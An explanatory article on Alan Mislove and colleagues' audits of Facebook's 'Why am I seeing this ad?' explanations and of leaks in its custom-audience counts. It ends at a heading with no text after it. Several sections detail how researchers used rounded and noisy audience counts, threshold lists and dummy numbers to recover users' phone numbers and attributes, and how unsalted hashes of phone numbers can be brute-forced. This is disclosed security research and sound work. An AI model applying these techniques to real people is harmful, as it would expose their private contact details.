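# Alan Mislove's studies of Facebook's ad explanations and its use of contact details for ad targeting

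## How Facebook let advertisers choose their audience

Facebook makes its money from advertising and lets each advertiser choose which users an ad should reach. In 2017 and early 2018, the computer scientist Alan Mislove and several colleagues tested that system from outside, using tools open to anyone who signed up as an advertiser, and published the results in three papers. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) compares the targeting the researchers chose for their own ads with the reasons Facebook gave users for seeing them. Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. *Privacy Risks with Facebook's PII-based Targeting* (Venkatadri, Andreou and colleagues, 2018) shows how an advertiser could work out a person's phone number from an email address alone, using the approximate head counts that Facebook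 provided. (PII is personally identifying information, which in these studies mostly means phone numbers and email addresses.) *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising* (Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues, 2019) shows that the contact details advertisers could use to reach people included phone numbers that users had given Facebook to secure their accounts, and numbers from their friends' address books.

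Mislove is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. He works on algorithmic auditing, which means studying from the outside how large automated systems treat their users. On his university web page, he lists two public posts: deputy US chief technology officer for privacy, at the White House science office, for most of 2023 and 2024, and senior privacy expert at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

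Athanasios Andreou, of the French engineering school EURECOM, was first author of the study of explanations, which he wrote with Giridhari Venkatadri, Oana Goga, Krishna Gummadi, Patrick Loiseau and Mislove. The same six and Yabing Liu wrote the study of leaking counts. Venkatadri was first author of that study and of the 2019 paper, which he wrote with Mislove, Elena Lucherini of Princeton and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern. Venkatadri was Mislove's doctoral student and now works at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

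### From personal data to an ad on the screen

Whether a person saw an ad depended on what Facebook believed about them, what the advertiser had asked for, how much other advertisers were bidding and who else was using the site at the time. Andreou and colleagues described this as three processes.

Facebook used an algorithm that outsiders could not inspect to turn raw information about users into attributes that advertisers could select, such as an interest in motherhood or the status of "new mover". Mislove and his colleagues call this process data inference. The information included users' profiles, the pages they liked and the posts they wrote. It also included their visits to other websites, if those sites carried a Facebook like button, a Facebook login or a tracking pixel (a snippet of code that sends Facebook a record of each visit). Some of it came from offline records such as loyalty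 cards.

Advertisers chose their audience by combining attributes that described the people they wanted, then set a price and a goal. An advertiser who chose the goal "reach", for example, was asking Facebook to show the ad to as many of those people as possible.

In the last step, matching, Facebook decided which ad to show by holding an auction among the campaigns then running each time a user was due to see an ad.

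Facebook explained two of these processes to users. Its data explanations covered inference, and appeared on the Ad Preferences settings page, which listed attributes that Facebook had attached to the user and gave some indication of why. Its ad explanations covered audience selection, and users reached them through a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button. Neither covered the auction. Andreou and colleagues also left the auction out of their tests, because its outcome depends on every competing campaign and every available user, and a full account would overwhelm a reader. Because ad explanations left out the auction, even a perfect one would have shown a user only what the advertiser had asked for, not why the ad won. For example, two neighbours might both fit an advertiser's description, but one might see the ad while a higher bidder took the space on the other's screen.

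A data explanation describes what Facebook did, whereas an ad explanation is Facebook's description of what the advertiser did.

### Attributes, data brokers and uploaded lists

Any advertiser could narrow an audience by location, age, gender and language. Andreou and colleagues divide the other targeting methods into three types, based on where the data came from.

Advertisers traditionally picked from attributes that Facebook computed itself. The menu of attributes varied with the country of the advertiser's account, so the researchers opened test accounts in ten countries and copied each menu. They collected 1,420 different attributes. The US menu had 614 that came from Facebook. Many were bland (81 described the user's mobile device), but others picked out expectant parents, people in an open relationship or people "likely to engage in politics (conservative)". The true number was higher,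 because advertisers could also find further interests by typing in free text. These were mostly tied to pages that users had liked, and the researchers did not try to count them.

Facebook also used records from data brokers, companies that compile and sell information about people. It linked these records to its own users and added the resulting attributes to the menu advertisers chose from, calling them "partner categories". In the United States, these made up 507 of the menu's 1,121 attributes, or about 45%.

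| Source of the attributes | Number on the US menu | US users with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 614 | 196 million |
| DLX (Datalogix) | 350 | 147 million |
| Acxiom | 128 | 152 million |
| Epsilon | 14 | 71 million |
| Experian | 5 | 131 million |
| Other | 10 | 145 million |

Data brokers supplied information that Facebook would have struggled to learn from likes and clicks. Acxiom sorted people by liquid assets, in bands from under $25,000 to over $3 million, and by whether they paid mainly with cash or with credit cards. DLX had data on the age of people's cars and whether they bought pain relief, and Epsilon had data on whether they gave to cancer charities. Brokers collect data from voter rolls, criminal records, surveys, supermarkets and drugstores, so Facebook could list these attributes for people who had done nothing on the site to reveal them. Acxiom's attributes alone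 covered more than three-quarters as many US users as Facebook's own did.

Advertisers could also target people from their own lists by using custom audiences, which Facebook introduced in 2012. The advertiser uploads personally identifiable information (PII), Facebook finds the matching accounts, and the advertiser can then show ads to those accounts. With a custom audience, the advertiser chooses the specific people it wants to reach, rather than describing a group, such as women in Seattle, and letting Facebook find its members.

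Advertisers could upload a list of people they wanted to reach, and Facebook accepted 15 types of information for identifying them. In their 2018 paper, Venkatadri and colleagues tested each type separately and found five that were enough on their own: an email address, a phone number, a phone's advertising identifier, and two identifiers that Facebook issued when someone installed the advertiser's app or liked its page. To match people by name, the advertiser had to give a first name and surname, plus a city and state, a ZIP code or a date of birth. An advertiser without a list could build a similar audience from visitors to its website by installing Facebook's tracking pixel there.

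### What happened to a list of phone numbers

Suppose a garden centre had the mobile numbers of 4,000 loyalty scheme customers and wanted to show them ads on Facebook. It would open the advertising site, choose to create a custom audience and select the file of numbers. According to Facebook's *Custom Audiences* (2013), an overview its security team wrote for clients worried about handing over customer data, the browser hashed the numbers so that they did not leave the garden centre's computer in readable form.

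A hash function turns any piece of text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and no formula can recover the text from the string. Facebook used a standard hash function called SHA-256. In an example from Meta's *Customer File Custom Audiences*, the current guide for developers, the phone number 15559876543 becomes a 64-character string beginning 1ef97083. Changing one digit of the number would produce a completely different string.

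The browser sent the 4,000 strings to Facebook over an encrypted connection. Facebook had already hashed its users' contact details, so it could compare the two sets. When a string from the garden centre matched one of Facebook's, Facebook added that user's account to the custom audience. Facebook said it then deleted all the garden centre's strings, whether or not they had matched. The security team allowed up to two days for this. In early 2017 Venkatadri and colleagues found that a few hours were usually enough, even for ten million records.

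Hashing hides a phone number much less well than this description suggests, because there are few enough possible numbers to try them all. Facebook's overview is right that nobody can run the function backwards, but anyone can hash every possible number and see which result matches. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *All the Numbers are US* (2021), put the number of possible mobile numbers at about half a billion in the US and up to 118 billion worldwide. Using one machine with two graphics processors, they searched the worldwide range for a million hashes at once, which took an average of 57 milliseconds per hash. They used SHA-1, an older function that is quicker to compute than SHA-256. The same method works with a slower function, but the search takes longer.

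The usual defence is a salt, random text that goes into the function along with the input, so that an attacker cannot prepare one table of outputs and use it against everybody. Facebook used no salt, as Venkatadri and colleagues noted in the 2019 paper, but one probably would not have helped. Facebook would have needed the salt to match the garden centre's strings with its own, and with the salt it could have searched for the numbers just as before.

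So hashing could not keep the list from Facebook. It was not meant to hide customers with Facebook accounts, since Facebook needed to recognise them. The numbers of customers without accounts were protected by Facebook's promise to delete the hashes and by a third-party audit, whose confidential details the company offered on request. In a July 2024 blog post, FTC staff called the idea that hashing preserves privacy "as old as it is flawed". One of their examples was BetterHelp, an online counselling service. The agency alleged that BetterHelp had sent Facebook hashed email addresses, and that Facebook had learned from them who was seeking help with their mental health and used this information to target ads.

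### The two counts that advertisers saw

Facebook told the garden centre roughly how many customers on its list matched Facebook accounts, but not which customers they were or which accounts were theirs. If 2,800 of the 4,000 customers were on Facebook, the garden centre learned that the total was about 2,800 and could pay to show all of them an ad. According to the security team's overview, Facebook gave only an approximate figure to prevent advertisers from identifying individual users "via statistical sampling". The 2018 study of counts tested whether the approximation achieved this.

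Facebook would build an audience of fewer than 20 people but would not run an ad to that audience alone. The minimum was higher at Pinterest and LinkedIn (100 people), Twitter (500) and Google (1,000).

Advertisers saw two different counts, and the later experiments depend on the difference between them. The *audience size* was Facebook's approximate count of all the accounts that matched an uploaded list, including rarely used ones. Facebook defined the narrower *potential reach* at the time as "the number of daily active people on Facebook that match the audience" an advertiser had set up. When Venkatadri and colleagues uploaded the phone numbers of 50 friends and relatives who had Facebook accounts, the audience size was 50 and the potential reach was 40.

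Potential reach was also more flexible than audience size. Facebook reported an audience size only for a single list or a single group of website visitors. It reported a potential reach for almost any combination an advertiser built, including several lists together, one list minus another, or an audience made from attributes alone. (The user numbers in the table above are potential reach figures that Andreou and colleagues obtained this way.) Advertisers could see the number without buying an ad, and it appeared within moments of changing the selection.

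The 2019 paper bases its central term, *targetable*, on this count. A phone number or email address is targetable if an advertiser can use it to reach an active Facebook user. A number could be untargetable because Facebook had not linked it to any account, or because the account's owner had stopped logging in.

In 2026 customer-list targeting works in much the same way. Meta still has advertisers hash phone numbers and email addresses with SHA-256 and compares the results with its own hashes. The audience counts have changed more. Facebook (2021) turned potential reach into a range and renamed it "estimated audience size", and Meta's developer reference, *Custom Audience*, now lists the count of matched people as a lower and an upper bound. According to Meta's *Ad Account Reachestimate*, an estimate for a custom audience may not be available for some businesses. In September 2025 Meta also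 began blocking custom audiences that suggest a health condition or a person's financial status. It can flag an audience's name, description and rule.

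## What the "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations left out

To check an ad explanation, a researcher needs to know what the advertiser selected. In 2017 only the advertiser and Facebook knew that, so Andreou and colleagues bought their own ads and aimed them at volunteers whose explanations they could collect.

The researchers collected ads and their explanations with a Chrome extension that detected posts tagged "Sponsored" and fetched Facebook's explanation for each. Thirty-five volunteers, mostly colleagues and relatives, used the extension, which gathered 26,173 different ads from all kinds of advertisers over five months. This data showed what the explanations looked like, but not whether they were accurate.

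The researchers ran 135 ad campaigns of their own. To reach the volunteers, they bid €25 per thousand views when Facebook was suggesting €7 to €8, and often targeted the city of about 150,000 people where most of the volunteers lived. In some campaigns they uploaded a list of US voters or French mobile numbers and added the volunteers to it, which kept the audience above Facebook's minimum of about 20. The ads suggested holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, each in slightly different words so that the researchers could tell them apart. Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and 14 volunteers supplied 254 explanations.

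### Six properties of an explanation

About three-quarters of the explanations that volunteers received had two parts. The first gave a reason as fact, such as that Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and listed an age range, a gender and a location that the advertiser might have chosen.

Andreou and colleagues defined testable properties of explanations rather than trying to decide what a good explanation is, which might depend on the reader. A regulator checking for discrimination might need every attribute, while a curious user might find the full list tiresome.

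Suppose a camera shop wants to reach people interested in either tennis or both photography and video games. Ana and Carl like photography and video games, and Ben likes tennis.

- An explanation is **correct** if the shop selected everything in it. If Facebook states as fact that the shop wanted people who like cooking, the explanation is incorrect.
- It is **misleading** if the first part is true but the second suggests something the shop never selected, such as living in Paris. The word "may" keeps it from being incorrect.
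- It is **complete** for Ana if it lists both photography and video games. An explanation written for everyone would have to include tennis as well.
- Explanations are **personalised** if Ana and Ben see different ones.
- They are **consistent** if Ana and Carl, who match the same attributes, see the same one.
- They are **deterministic** if Ana sees the same one every time she gets an ad with this targeting.

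Facebook personalised its explanations. When the researchers targeted people who had either of two interests, each volunteer saw only the interest that applied to them. The explanations also looked consistent across volunteers. For 61 of the 65 ads that reached several volunteers, everyone saw the same text, and in the other four cases the volunteers had different attributes. But about 3% of the ads that a volunteer saw more than once came with different explanations, in just over half of these cases because the location in the second part of the explanation had changed.

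### One reason at most

The explanations were incomplete. The researchers ran 51 campaigns that required two attributes and 28 that required three. Every volunteer who received one of these ads had all the required attributes, but Facebook never named more than one. It also never named more than one for any of the 26,173 ads in the wider collection, leaving aside the part of the explanation worded with "may".

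To test which attribute Facebook would name, the researchers ran 23 campaigns that each paired two attributes of the same type, one more common than the other. All 52 explanations from these campaigns named the more common attribute. One pair was video games, an interest of 915 million users, and photography, an interest of 659 million. Facebook named video games, though photography would have been more informative because it ruled out more people. The researchers also tried two pairs in both orders, and the order made no difference.

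When an ad's targeting attributes were of different types, the type determined which one the explanation showed. Demographic attributes took priority, followed by interests, then lists of PII that the advertiser had uploaded, then behaviours. The table groups the 61 campaigns used to test this. Some campaigns in the rows without "uploaded list" also used an uploaded list.

| Types combined in the campaign | Type that Facebook named | Campaigns |
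|---|---|---|
| Demographic and behaviour | Demographic | 7 |
| Demographic and interest | Demographic | 5 |
| Demographic and uploaded list | Demographic | 4 |
| Interest and behaviour | Interest | 5 |
| Interest and uploaded list | Interest | 36 |
| Uploaded list and behaviour | Uploaded list | 4 |

The sample of only 14 people hardly matters for judging whether the explanations are complete. One explanation that leaves out an attribute proves that they are not always complete, and the researchers had dozens of these.

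The selection rule also predicts what Facebook would do in cases nobody tried. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the results with attributes of the same type, because if Facebook had picked at random, the odds of getting the more common attribute in all 23 campaigns would have been about one in eight million. But the results would have looked the same if Facebook had used another measure that correlates with popularity, such as how often advertisers chose an attribute. The evidence that interests take precedence over uploaded lists is strong, but the rest of the order of types is based on only a handful of campaigns. Andreou and colleagues say that their results suggest the rule but do not prove it.

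Advertisers could exclude people with a given attribute, but Facebook did not mention the exclusion in its explanations for any of the three campaigns that tested this, or anywhere in the wider collection. When an advertiser used an attribute from a data broker, Facebook named the broker but not the attribute. A user might learn that an ad was "based on data provided by Acxiom", but not whether that data concerned their savings or their charitable giving. People whom an advertiser reached through an uploaded list learned that they were on a customer list, but not whether the advertiser had their phone number, email address or something else.

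Facebook also added a reason that the researchers had not chosen. They set no location in 65 campaigns, but every explanation still suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near the place where the volunteer was at the time. This is misleading by the paper's definitions, though the researchers did not think it was deliberate. They guessed that Facebook filled in the user's current location whenever the advertiser left that field blank.

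### Hiding a sensitive attribute behind a common one

If Facebook names only the most common attribute, an advertiser can choose what the user will read. For example, an advertiser targeting people interested in a particular illness could add a second condition that nearly everybody meets, such as an interest in Facebook itself. The audience would barely shrink, but the explanation would mention Facebook and leave out the illness.

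Andreou and colleagues give "all mobile devices", an attribute that covered two billion people, as another example of a decoy, but it is weaker than they imply. They list attributes about mobile devices as behaviours, which came last in the order of types. Adding "all mobile devices" should therefore hide another behaviour, but not an interest, a demographic attribute or an uploaded list. It could still hide some sensitive targeting, because Facebook's "multicultural affinity" attributes, which picked out people whose activity on the site suggested, for instance, a Hispanic affinity, were also behaviours.

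In *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* (2019), study co-author Oana Goga describes an ad that the team targeted at a list of volunteers' email addresses, with interests in photography and Facebook as further conditions. Facebook's explanation included only the volunteers' interest in Facebook, which they shared with 1.3 billion people, and left out that the advertiser had their email addresses.

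Goga also suggests that an advertiser could hide that it was targeting people earning under $20,000 by adding "interested in Facebook" or "used a mobile phone". This is doubtful, because income data came from brokers and the researchers never worked out where broker attributes ranked in Facebook's order of precedence. If Facebook treated income as demographic, neither addition would have hidden it.

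An advertiser could discriminate more easily by excluding a group, without needing a decoy attribute, because exclusions never appeared in explanations. The excluded people would not see the ad, and those who did see it would have no sign that anyone had been excluded.

The gaps also affect researchers who use explanations as data. For *Measuring the Facebook Advertising Ecosystem*, a 2019 follow-up, Andreou, Silva and colleagues collected ads from 622 people, most of them in Brazil. They used AdAnalyst, a version of the browser extension that also showed users statistics about who was targeting them. Uploaded lists appeared as the reason for only 3% of ads, although 79% of the users had received at least one such ad. The true share was probably higher, because an ad targeted using both a list and an interest would have been counted under interests. The researchers could not tell how much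 higher, since they did not know how often advertisers combined the two.

### Explanations of what Facebook had inferred

The 2018 study also tested the data explanations on the Ad Preferences page, which the extension copied daily for each volunteer. Facebook listed an average of 247 attributes per volunteer, and about 4% of them changed from one day to the next. The page kept no history, so a user who looked in June could not see which attributes Facebook had listed in May.

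Facebook gave reasons only for interests, and 97% of those reasons were too vague to act on. A typical reason was that the user had liked a page related to the interest. Facebook did not name the page, so a user who wanted to remove the interest would not know which page to unlike.

The page listed no broker attributes. Two of the researchers' campaigns reached volunteers through broker attributes missing from their pages, which shows that advertisers could use information that users could not see. A Facebook representative cited in the study said the company deliberately omitted these attributes because it had not collected the data itself.

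The researchers found no sign that the reasons Facebook gave were false, though they tested this only once. They set up a new account and liked 22 pages about politics and television. Facebook attributed all 27 interests it inferred to page likes.

### Facebook's reply

The news site Quartz asked Facebook about the findings on ad explanations. Matt Hural, a product manager, replied that in the company's research people said "they prefer a few reasons why an ad was delivered". Facebook also told Quartz that it reviewed every ad and aimed to catch malicious advertisers before their ads were published. It was working to fix the location fault.

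Mislove agreed that too much detail could overwhelm people, and said, "We recognize that making an explanation is not a trivial thing." But he pointed out that Facebook "obviously has the data", since it knows what each advertiser selected.

Hural's argument supports short explanations, but it does not explain why Facebook gave one reason when people wanted a few, or why Facebook chose the least informative one. An explanation that named photography instead of video games would have been just as short. The review process might stop a discriminatory ad, but users and outside researchers would have to take Facebook's word that it had.

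Facebook defended the word "may" by saying that its algorithm could have shown someone an ad for reasons the advertiser had not selected. That is true of the auction, but it does not apply to this sentence, which suggested that the *advertiser* wanted to reach people in a certain place.

### What has changed since

Facebook dealt with the missing broker attributes by ending broker targeting. In March 2018, a month after Andreou and colleagues presented their study, it announced that it would close Partner Categories over the next six months, according to Axios' *Facebook shutting down third-party ad targeting tool* (2018). Facebook gave privacy as its reason. It was then under pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million users.

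A year later, Facebook expanded its explanations for ads targeted with uploaded lists. In its announcement, *Why Am I Seeing This?* (Sethuraman, 2019), it promised details such as when the advertiser had uploaded the information and whether a marketing partner had helped run the ad, but it did not promise to tell users which of their contact details the advertiser had used.

The change closest to the study's main finding came in July 2019. In *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads*, Thulasi (2019) wrote that the tool had previously highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons". It seems to have picked the most common attribute, which is not necessarily the most relevant. Thulasi said Facebook would now show more of the targeting, including the interests or categories that had matched the user to the ad, and would be clearer about where the information came from. Facebook also added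 a tab to Ad Preferences showing which businesses had uploaded a list with the user's details and which advertisers had used it.

In 2023 Meta began to explain part of its role in deciding who sees an ad. *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023) announced that users would see summaries of how their activity on and off Facebook "may inform" the machine learning models that choose ads. Meta later extended these explanations to Instagram, and they reached Reels, its short videos, in April 2025. Three Meta engineers, Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, said the feature was difficult to build partly because the models draw on extremely complex data and make connections that are not intuitive.

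By then advertisers were also doing less of the targeting themselves. Meta's Advantage+ tools let them leave the choice of audience largely to its AI, which uses people's past purchases, browsing and responses to ads. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 Facebook ads from 201 people in early 2024 to re-examine the explanations. For 67% of the ads for local things, like events or houses for sale in a particular town, the explanation listed only broad facts such as the user's age, gender, language and country.

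Castleman and Korolova did not place these ads, so they could not check whether the explanations left out anything the advertisers had selected. They think AI targeting is a likely cause but cannot confirm it. If a local business left the choice to Meta, "adults in the United States" might fully describe the audience it requested. The explanation would then pass the 2018 test for completeness but give the user almost no information about why they saw the ad.

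Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to give users "meaningful information about the main parameters" that determined who would see an ad. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal paper on online advertising, notes that Facebook provided a link to general information about other factors, and presumes that these do not count as main parameters. But if an advertiser requires everyone in the audience to have three attributes, it is hard to see how Facebook could call only one of them "main".

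The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent yearly audits. In *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues reviewed the first audit reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They examined how the auditors had checked compliance with rules including the ban on targeting ads with sensitive data, but they did not cover the rule on ad explanations. Regulators have so far pressed Meta on other points. The European Commission's preliminary findings concern researchers' access to data, the reporting of illegal content and appeals against moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

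Goga returned to the subject with Ines Abdelaziz in *A Year Under the DSA* (2026). They gathered 48,511 explanations from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and examined the public ad archives that the DSA requires, to assess how well the platforms disclose their targeting. To find out what an explanation leaves out, a researcher also needs a record of what the advertiser selected, either from an archive that publishes it or, as in 2017, from buying the ad.

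## How audience counts leaked personal data and became a research tool

Facebook's advertising tools worked with groups of users, but an advertiser who controlled who was in a group could learn about one person in it. The computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova, who later co-wrote the 2024 study of ad explanations, demonstrated this in 2011. According to Venkatadri and colleagues, she combined attributes such as age, sex and city until only one Facebook user fitted the description. She then ran several ads to that description, each with a different value for a trait she wanted to discover, such as sexual orientation. The ad that the user clicked showed which value was correct.

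Facebook responded by setting the minimum audience at 20 people. But *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) showed that advertisers could still deliver ads exclusively to one chosen user without any PII. The minimum also did little to protect the counts, because advertisers could still add a smaller audience to a larger one, or subtract it, and see how the total changed.

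### Rounding and duplicates

Between January and March 2017, Venkatadri and colleagues requested the potential reach of more than 58,000 combinations of audiences and attributes, and found that Facebook simply rounded the counts. The reported reach was never below 20. It was always a multiple of 10 up to 1,000, a multiple of 100 up to 10,000, and rounded more coarsely above that. A thousand requests in a row for the same audience returned the same number, and adding people to a list never lowered its count.

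Rounding hides the exact size of a group, but adding one person can still change the rounded count. One list of 300 voters had a potential reach of 30, which rose to 40 when one more voter was added.

Facebook also removed duplicates. When the researchers uploaded the email addresses and phone numbers of 50 friends and relatives, the audience size was 50. When the phone numbers belonged to 50 other people, it was 100. This made sense for advertisers, who would not want to count a customer twice, but it made the count depend on which details belonged to the same person.

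Suppose an advertiser uploads 84 phone numbers, each belonging to a different Facebook user, and Facebook rounds the audience count to the nearest ten, showing 80. One more person would bring the total to 85, which Facebook would show as 90. The advertiser then adds an email address that it knows belongs to a Facebook user. If the count rises to 90, the address belongs to someone not yet on the list. If it stays at 80, the address and one of the phone numbers belong to the same person.

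The researchers call a list on such an edge a *threshold audience*. One yes-or-no test might show only that someone's number is among 84, but advertisers could upload millions of possible numbers at a time. By repeating the test with different lists, the researchers could narrow the possibilities to one number.

### Phone numbers and website visitors

The researchers tried this on 22 friends and relatives, starting from their email addresses. They found the phone numbers of all eight volunteers in France and 11 of the 14 in the Boston area. Of the other three, one had never given Facebook a number, and two had given several, which made the results unclear until the researchers extended the method.

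There were too few volunteers for these figures to give a reliable success rate, but the researchers could explain every failure. The Boston test was easier than a real attack might be because it covered only two area codes, while the French test covered all 200 million possible mobile numbers. Uploading the French lists took a week, but an attacker could reuse them for any number of people. After the upload, each successful search took less than 20 minutes.

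Advertisers could also identify visitors to their own websites. The researchers put Facebook's tracking pixel on a test page and asked 20 of 40 volunteers to visit it. They used the audience counts to correctly identify all 20 who had not visited and 18 of the 20 who had. The other two had browser extensions that blocked the pixel.

In a harder test, the researchers tried to recover visitors' phone numbers without starting from their email addresses. Of the 14 volunteers who visited the page, ten were daily active users with a phone number on Facebook and no blocker. The researchers recovered the phone numbers of nine of these ten in about an hour, while the tenth had given Facebook more than one number.

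An advertiser could do all this without running an ad or paying anything, and the people affected could not detect it. Venkatadri and colleagues warned that a government could use the method to identify dissidents, and that thieves could use it to find phone numbers to hijack. In Wired's *Facebook bug could let advertisers get your phone number* (2018), Mislove said Facebook and Google were "de facto data brokers" that made data available indirectly to many different people without selling it.

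Twitter, LinkedIn and other platforms offered similar tools. "Our worry is that these could be inadvertently leaking information," Mislove said in Northeastern University's *Researchers find leaky apps that put privacy at risk*. The researchers did not test the other platforms. They pointed out that a higher minimum audience size would offer little protection, because an attacker could pad a list with voter records.

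### Counting details instead of people

Venkatadri and colleagues proposed that Facebook remove duplicates by contact detail instead of by person. If an advertiser uploaded a phone number and an email address in separate records, and both matched accounts, Facebook would count two, even if both details belonged to the same user. If one record contained both, Facebook would keep only one, chosen by a fixed order of priority. The count would be the same whoever owned the details, so it could not reveal a link between them. The researchers proved this mathematically, including for combinations of lists.

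The researchers' proposal would overcount people when a list contains two types of detail for one person. They thought this acceptable because Facebook was already giving advertisers inexact numbers. They acknowledged that an advertiser could still find out whether a particular phone number or email address matched any account.

Facebook chose a stricter version and stopped showing counts for any audience built from more than one type of PII, or for combinations of audiences built from different types. Steve Weis, who worked on the problem at Facebook and later left the company, explained the objection to double-counting in a 2019 talk, *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising*. He said that advertisers needed accurate figures and that Facebook might be sued for overstating them. He called the change a stopgap, and said that even this narrow restriction led hundreds of customers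 to ask where their estimates had gone.

Facebook paid the researchers a $5,000 bounty, but accounts differ on how quickly it acted. In The Daily Beast's *Facebook flaw could have exposed users’ personal info to advertisers*, Facebook said it had fixed the flaw in December 2017, when the researchers contacted it. Weis also dates the disclosure to December. According to the security company Sophos, however, the researchers reported the flaw at the end of May and Facebook closed it on 22 December, almost seven months later. In their paper, the researchers thank two people at CNIL, the French data protection authority, for helping to bring the problem to Facebook's attention, which suggests that getting a response took some effort.

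### Noise that depended on the list

When the researchers returned to the counts in early 2018, this time to study where Facebook got its contact details, rounding alone no longer explained them because Facebook was now adding random noise. A list of 77 phone numbers had a potential reach of 70, and adding three more numbers lowered it to 50.

In the earlier study, Venkatadri and colleagues warned that noise alone would not be enough. If Facebook adds a new random number from 0 to 19 each time an advertiser requests a count, two audiences that differ by one person will share most of their possible counts, but each will have one that the other lacks. That count has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing each time the advertiser requests a count for that audience. After 45 requests for each audience, the chance that neither of these counts has appeared is 0.95 to the power of 90, or about 1%.

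Facebook guarded against this by tying the noise to the uploaded list. An advertiser who repeated a query or uploaded the same list again would normally get the same noise, and so learn nothing new. But Venkatadri and colleagues found that the noise depended on every record in the list, including records that matched nobody. They made dummy phone numbers by adding 20 random digits to Italy's country code, far more than any real Italian number has. They uploaded the same 60 real numbers 400 times, each time with a different dummy, and got counts of 20, 30, 40 and 50, although the people in the audience had not changed.

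Each dummy therefore gave a new sample of the noise. Facebook allowed only 500 custom audiences per advertising account, so the researchers uploaded 50 audiences of one dummy each and added them to the real list two at a time. Fifty dummies make 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 different pairs, each giving one sample, and collecting them all took up to 20 minutes.

The samples showed that Facebook calculated the count in three steps. It rounded the true number in steps of two, added noise drawn evenly from a range of 20 consecutive values, and rounded the result in steps of ten. The researchers confirmed the rounding to twos by adding six active users to a list one at a time. The pattern of counts shifted only when they added the first, third and fifth users.

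### Detecting one more person

To test a phone number, the researchers needed a list on the edge between two of these steps of two, so that one more active user would raise the rounded number by two. Suppose the list contains 53 active users, which Facebook rounds down to 52. Adding one user makes 54. If the noise runs from 0 to 19 and the last step also rounds down, the 20 possible noise values produce these counts:

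| Count shown | Noise values before | Noise values after | Expected samples before | Expected samples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 6 | 490 | 368 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 613 | 613 |
| 70 | 2 | 4 | 123 | 245 |

The extra person moves two of the 20 noise values out of the lowest row. Two-twentieths of 1,225 is 122.5, so the lowest count should appear about 123 fewer times. Venkatadri and colleagues treated a drop of more than 90 as a match. They chose this cut-off because, in their earlier tests, the change from one list to the next had always been either at most 60 or at least 90.

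They then checked ten dummy phone numbers and email addresses, along with three phone numbers and two email addresses of their own. The test classified all the dummies as untargetable and all five real details as targetable.

The cut-off is better at preventing false matches than missed ones. If the samples behave like independent draws, chance would typically change the tally for the lowest count by 15 to 25, so a drop of 90 by chance alone would be very rare. A real match should lower the tally by about 123, but the drop could fall short of 90 in up to about one check in ten. Five correct results out of five are too few to rule out an error rate like that. But when the researchers used the check to study seven sources of contact details, they repeated it daily for a month, so they had many chances to catch a match they had missed.

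Audience counts were a more reliable test than running an ad to each number, because an ad could lose the auction and never appear even if the number was targetable. The researchers also used the counts to confirm beforehand that a new phone number was not already linked to someone else's account.

### Facebook's second reply

The researchers also reported this method to Facebook. The security team replied that it was not a vulnerability and closed the report. The team said that showing a phone number or email address was tied to "a Facebook account" did not qualify for a bounty, and that without the user's ID, the behaviour was "considered extremely low risk".

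The earlier method exposed more, because a stranger who had someone's email address could use it to obtain their phone number. With the later one, the stranger must already have the number and learns only that it matches some active user. Weis still regarded this as an information leak, since Facebook offered no other tool for checking whether a phone number had an account.

Facebook soon withdrew the count for another reason. In March 2018, the Northeastern team and Krishna Gummadi reported that advertisers could use it to discover a person's attributes. In MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences*, Mislove gave the example of gender. An advertiser would add the person's email address to a list whose count was at a rounding threshold, then select "female". If the count rose, the person was a woman. The same method could work for each of roughly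 1,200 attributes. The December fix did not prevent this, because the advertiser needed only one type of PII.

Facebook stopped showing potential reach for custom audiences within a week of the report, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It rewarded the researchers again and said it had found no evidence of misuse, though MarTech questioned how the company could tell. Weis says Facebook later gave the researchers a larger grant for work on privacy-preserving statistics.

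### What advertisers see now

Facebook restored the counts in stages. In November 2018, it announced in *Updates* (Ivanov, 2018) that certain advertisers could again see the sizes of their custom audiences. It restored potential reach estimates in 2019. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Reinstating Reach Estimates In Custom Audiences*, Facebook had made the rounding more complex, improved its detection of misuse, and limited the number of audiences and automated requests per account. Facebook said it had worked with the researchers on the problem, as MarTech's *Facebook brings back reach estimates for Custom Audiences* reported.

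Limits on requests slow an attack, but Venkatadri and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a determined attacker could spread the work across several accounts. Weis made the same point about Facebook's options, and added that ordinary advertisers create so many audiences that no single limit would suit them all.

The 2021 change from single numbers to ranges had a different stated purpose. Gupta (2021), in *Updates to Potential Reach and pre-campaign estimates*, described it as a way to make Facebook's figures consistent with each other and with those of other platforms. AdExchanger's *Facebook is updating its pre-campaign audience estimates to be less specific* suggested another motive, as advertisers were suing Facebook for allegedly inflating potential reach by including fake and duplicate accounts.

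A range may be no safer than a rounded number, because its bounds must also change at some point as an audience grows. Meta's developer reference includes an example with bounds of 4,900 and 5,100 for an audience of about 5,000 people. One extra person might still cause a detectable change, depending on how Meta calculates the bounds, which it does not explain in the reference.

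## Which phone numbers reached advertisers, and how Facebook and regulators responded

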